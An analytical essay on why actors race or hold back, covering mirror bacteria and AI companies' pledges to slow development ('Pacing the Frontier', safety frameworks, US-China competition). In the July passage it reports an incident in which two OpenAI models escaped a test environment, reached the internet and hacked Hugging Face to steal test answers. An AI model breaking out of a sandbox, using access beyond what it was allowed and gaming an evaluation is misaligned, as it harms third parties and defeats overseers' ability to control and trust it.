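If the warning is right, neither of the two payoff tables fits. A state that builds a mirror bacterium first gains nothing and endangers itself, so its best choice is not to build one, whatever its rivals do. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) therefore advise the United States to commit to not building one even if it suspects that others are trying. They expect the danger to come from people who reject the warning, think they can control the organism or want it as a weapon.

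Because of the first two groups, the unilateralist's curse applies here. Even if the step is obviously harmful, with a true value of −3, the chance that at least one of a thousand capable laboratories takes it is 74 per cent. The number of capable laboratories could well grow. The UN board, as quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), expects continued progress to reduce the cost and widen the range of actors who might try.

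### What the cases have in common

| Case | Early profit | Visibility | Capable actors | Scientific norms | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, 1939–45 | Uncertain gains in battle | Use obvious at once, stocks partly hidden | Several major powers | Weak, since chemists developed it for their governments | Ordinary bombs and shells |
| Biological weapons after 1969 | Little | Very poor | Several states | Divided between open opposition and secret work | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers |
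| Solar geoengineering | None until a government pays | Good for large-scale use, poor for small releases | Many governments | Strong but weakening | Cutting emissions, which is slower and costs more |
| Mirror bacteria | Almost none | Poor | None yet | Strong but recent | Other ways to make mirror molecules |

The actors that held back usually had another way to get most of what they wanted. Solar geoengineering has the poorest substitute, and the norm against it is also weakening. But a substitute alone is not enough. The makers of leaded petrol knew of other ways to stop engines knocking and still chose lead, which offered them a large and immediate profit. None of the technologies in the table offered a similar profit, so they are weak evidence of how actors respond to one that does. CFCs did earn money, and their makers gave them up only once they expected regulation and profitable replacements.

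Whether one actor's restraint spreads to others depends partly on whether they can see it. Rivals could see at once whether an enemy had used gas, and they matched each other's restraint, but they could not see inside a Soviet vaccine plant. Mirror bacteria are closer to the Soviet case, since Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life, but a test for the organism would not reveal a laboratory still trying to build it.

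Scientific norms seem to work best early, while a field is small and depends on a few funders. Crutzen's essay shows how easily one respected person can weaken such a norm, and He Jiankui's gene-edited babies show that a single scientist can ignore it. His experiment harmed a few children at most, but a single laboratory that made a mirror bacterium could cause the whole catastrophe. Even a norm that nearly every laboratory followed would therefore need to be backed by laws and controls on key materials.

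## AI companies that would slow down if their rivals did

Leading AI developers often say that they would go more slowly if their competitors did too. Such a conditional promise can be tested only if the developer specifies which rivals must slow down, how much it would slow down in return, and how to verify both. Without these details, nobody can show that the developer has broken its promise, because nobody can show that the condition has been met.

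An actor's promise to slow down if its rivals do reveals little on its own. The promise is true in an assurance game and false in a prisoner's dilemma, but actors have a reason to make it in both. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in an assurance game, an actor that intends to race can have a reason to promise restraint. With the payoffs in the second table, it gets 2 instead of 1 if it persuades its rival to hold back.

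Suppose instead that A and B can each sign a binding contract that obliges both to hold back if both sign, and leaves both free to race otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both sign and 1 if either refuses, so neither can lose by signing. Even a company that would race against a restrained rival should therefore support a rule that binds everyone, so what it does before such a rule exists is better evidence of its intentions than its support for the rule.

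### From Davos to "Pacing the Frontier"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the same meeting that he would prefer a slower timetable, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He suggested that if the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and the two could work something out. Neither man said how much his company would slow down.

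In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

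Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a letter asking the US government to back international work on ways, both technical and political, of controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signers want the option to buy time, and say that competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not promise to slow down themselves, even if others did.

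By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the statement's signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

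On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed a three-step plan. He was worried about AI's growing ability to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and about what a more capable group of AI agents might have done in the Hugging Face attack. He argued that spending an extra year or two on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

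- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a company easier to check but does not slow it down. The second step may need the government's help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Altman quickly promised to admit outside evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right".

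### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some earlier promises did not depend on rivals slowing down too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set. The sixteen included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Several companies' own safety policies let them take more account of what rivals do.

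OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind stated in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

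Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. Later versions of its policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop on its own and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that the company would still consider delaying if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

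There is a case for these clauses, since a careful company that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But they can also let the least careful rival lower everyone's standards, and among several rivals at least one may well be careless even if each is fairly reliable. Each company can also truthfully say that it adds little to the danger, but if five companies each add a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the total is nearly 10 per cent.

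### Pauses, releases and spending

OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for anyone else. Altman said the incident had forced it to pause model training, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a pause in parts of its frontier development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. But a company whose models have just broken into another firm has its own reasons to stop and fix them. The pause is therefore better evidence that a visible accident can make a developer slow down than that OpenAI would slow down if a rival did.

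About six weeks after disclosing the attack, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A few days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days after that, OpenAI revealed that a still more powerful model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down.

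Investment continued too. Five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. A company could make these appeals sincerely and still spend on data centres, because if it expects the race to continue, it has to order computing power well in advance, and it can use some of it for safety research. But it will have to pay the bills whether or not it slows down, which makes slowing down later more expensive.

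Anthropic's clearest act of restraint came on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model from November to at least January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Amodei described the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

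Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times the 14 days Anthropic adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The table adds up the waits on that assumption.

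| Wait for each new model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | about 1 year |
| 90 days | about 1.5 years |

These totals are upper limits, since a company can keep working with its previous model while it waits. Only the legal rule could provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. One would expect the gap between the two waits, because a company that slows down alone bears the whole cost. The gap also fits Gan's estimate that a common rule would slow laboratories far more than they would slow themselves.

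It is uncertain how much the six-week delay hurts Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Investors may have thought the delay would do the company little harm, or that it made an expensive accident less likely, though the shares had also been recovering from a fall.

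The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that AI assistance had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. At double speed, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks, or in 92 weeks if all its progress stops for six weeks of that year.

### Two declarations without a speed limit

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company training frontier models is to have internal controls, a separate internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set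 safety standards.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the same day OpenAI launched a range of products that act more independently, and that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. Altman said OpenAI would put off going public until it could make confident decisions about safety.

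The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

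Neither document limits how fast a company may develop its models, how large its training runs may be, or how much AI research it may automate. Each also leaves out important rivals. No Chinese company has signed the accord, and the Paris Call lacks Google and Meta. A company that waits for all its competitors to slow down cannot treat either document as proof that they have. But the outside auditors and evaluators could eventually supply some of the information about rivals' progress that helps sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

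### Washington and Beijing

The American government has done more to delay the release of AI models than to slow their development. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In practice, the government used stronger measures. Its export controls took Anthropic's best models offline that month, and it also had OpenAI limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system.

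A company can still use a model that is awaiting release to build the next one in its own laboratories. Release controls do not restrict this process, which is what most worries the signers of "Pacing the Frontier". The US government has also rejected a general slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

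Chinese statements on AI safety are mixed. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, saying a driver can't accelerate confidently without them, and warned against disorderly competition between countries. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for international cooperation on safety, and a national safety framework published that September covers the risk of losing control of AI. Companies must register public generative AI services with the authorities, though much of the review involved concerns content the government forbids.

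But none of these documents proposes a slower pace. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese developers have kept releasing stronger models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A small and rare exception was Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

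This record supports the claim that China will not stop on its own. It provides much less evidence about whether China would accept a mutual, verifiable limit, since Washington has publicly ruled out a pause instead of proposing one. There has been some cooperation, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes American steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

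China's willingness to join a slowdown would also depend on the terms. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that democracies coordinate on safety while denying advanced chips to their adversaries. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders agree, they would see a slowdown that kept China behind as closer to gradual defeat than to mutual restraint. Tighter chip controls may protect the American lead and so make it easier for American companies to slow down, but they also give China less reason to join.

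How much American companies could slow down before China caught up depends on how one measures the lead. Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to twelve months, in which case a six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of it. By Raschka's figure of 93 days for the best open-weight model, the same delay would use up 45 per cent. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if they had less American work to learn from. Competition with China is therefore a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks shared by all American companies.

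### Sincere, trapped or protecting a lead?

Three explanations could account for why companies ask for a slowdown while continuing to race, and each predicts different conduct. Their leaders may sincerely want a slowdown but doubt that rivals would join in, as in an assurance game. The companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma and want a rule that binds everyone. Or the leading companies may want regulation that protects them from competitors.

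| Account | If rivals visibly slow down without a rule | Attitude to inspection | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Slows down too | Welcomes it for itself and others | One that gives everyone confidence |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keeps racing | Wants to see rivals but remain hidden | One that binds everyone |
| Protecting a lead | Keeps racing | Welcomes checks it can easily afford | One that costs challengers more |

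The first column would best distinguish the assurance game from the other two, but nobody has yet observed a general slowdown for a company to respond to. OpenAI's partial pause was too closely tied to its own accident to be a good test. Companies have done some matching on inspection. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, and Altman made the same promise within hours. That fits the assurance game, although the promise was fairly easy to match.

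Lobbying is better evidence, because a company can lose something it wants through it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that races mainly because it can't be sure its rivals would slow down should want such audits, unless it thinks the proposals are badly designed. A company that wants to burden smaller challengers might also welcome them. Opposing them fits better with a company that wants to stay free to race.

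Anthropic has drawn most of the suspicion that companies are protecting a lead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei asked for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors.

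Other parts of Anthropic's programme fit this account less well. The law Amodei proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would escape its costs. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with the new rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports both positions. A company that wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single federal law that replaced state rules and limited its liability.

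Mowshowitz objects instead to what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei believes that a successful company can induce others to copy its safety practices, partly because good candidates choose employers with such practices. He says this works best for the company in the lead, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic then draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He does not think this trade is worth making if the best current practices are still inadequate. His objection does not assume that Anthropic is insincere.

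The motives of employees and companies can also differ. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, vouches for the sincerity of the other signers he knows in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Both men can be right, because a company full of worried people may still race if its investors and managers expect to lose too much by stopping.

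So far, no single account fits the evidence for the whole industry. Anthropic's proposals are hard to explain as only an attempt at protection, and OpenAI's lobbying is hard to reconcile with a simple lack of assurance. Both companies have taken small steps alone and asked everyone to take larger ones, which fits either of the first two accounts.

Anthropic's six-week training delay could provide a better test. If OpenAI or Google also postponed a training run or adopted a waiting period before any law required it, the assurance account would become more plausible, especially if neither had just suffered an accident. If they used the delay to get ahead, that would favour the other two accounts. But the test depends on outsiders seeing what the companies do, and most of the relevant work happens before a model is released.
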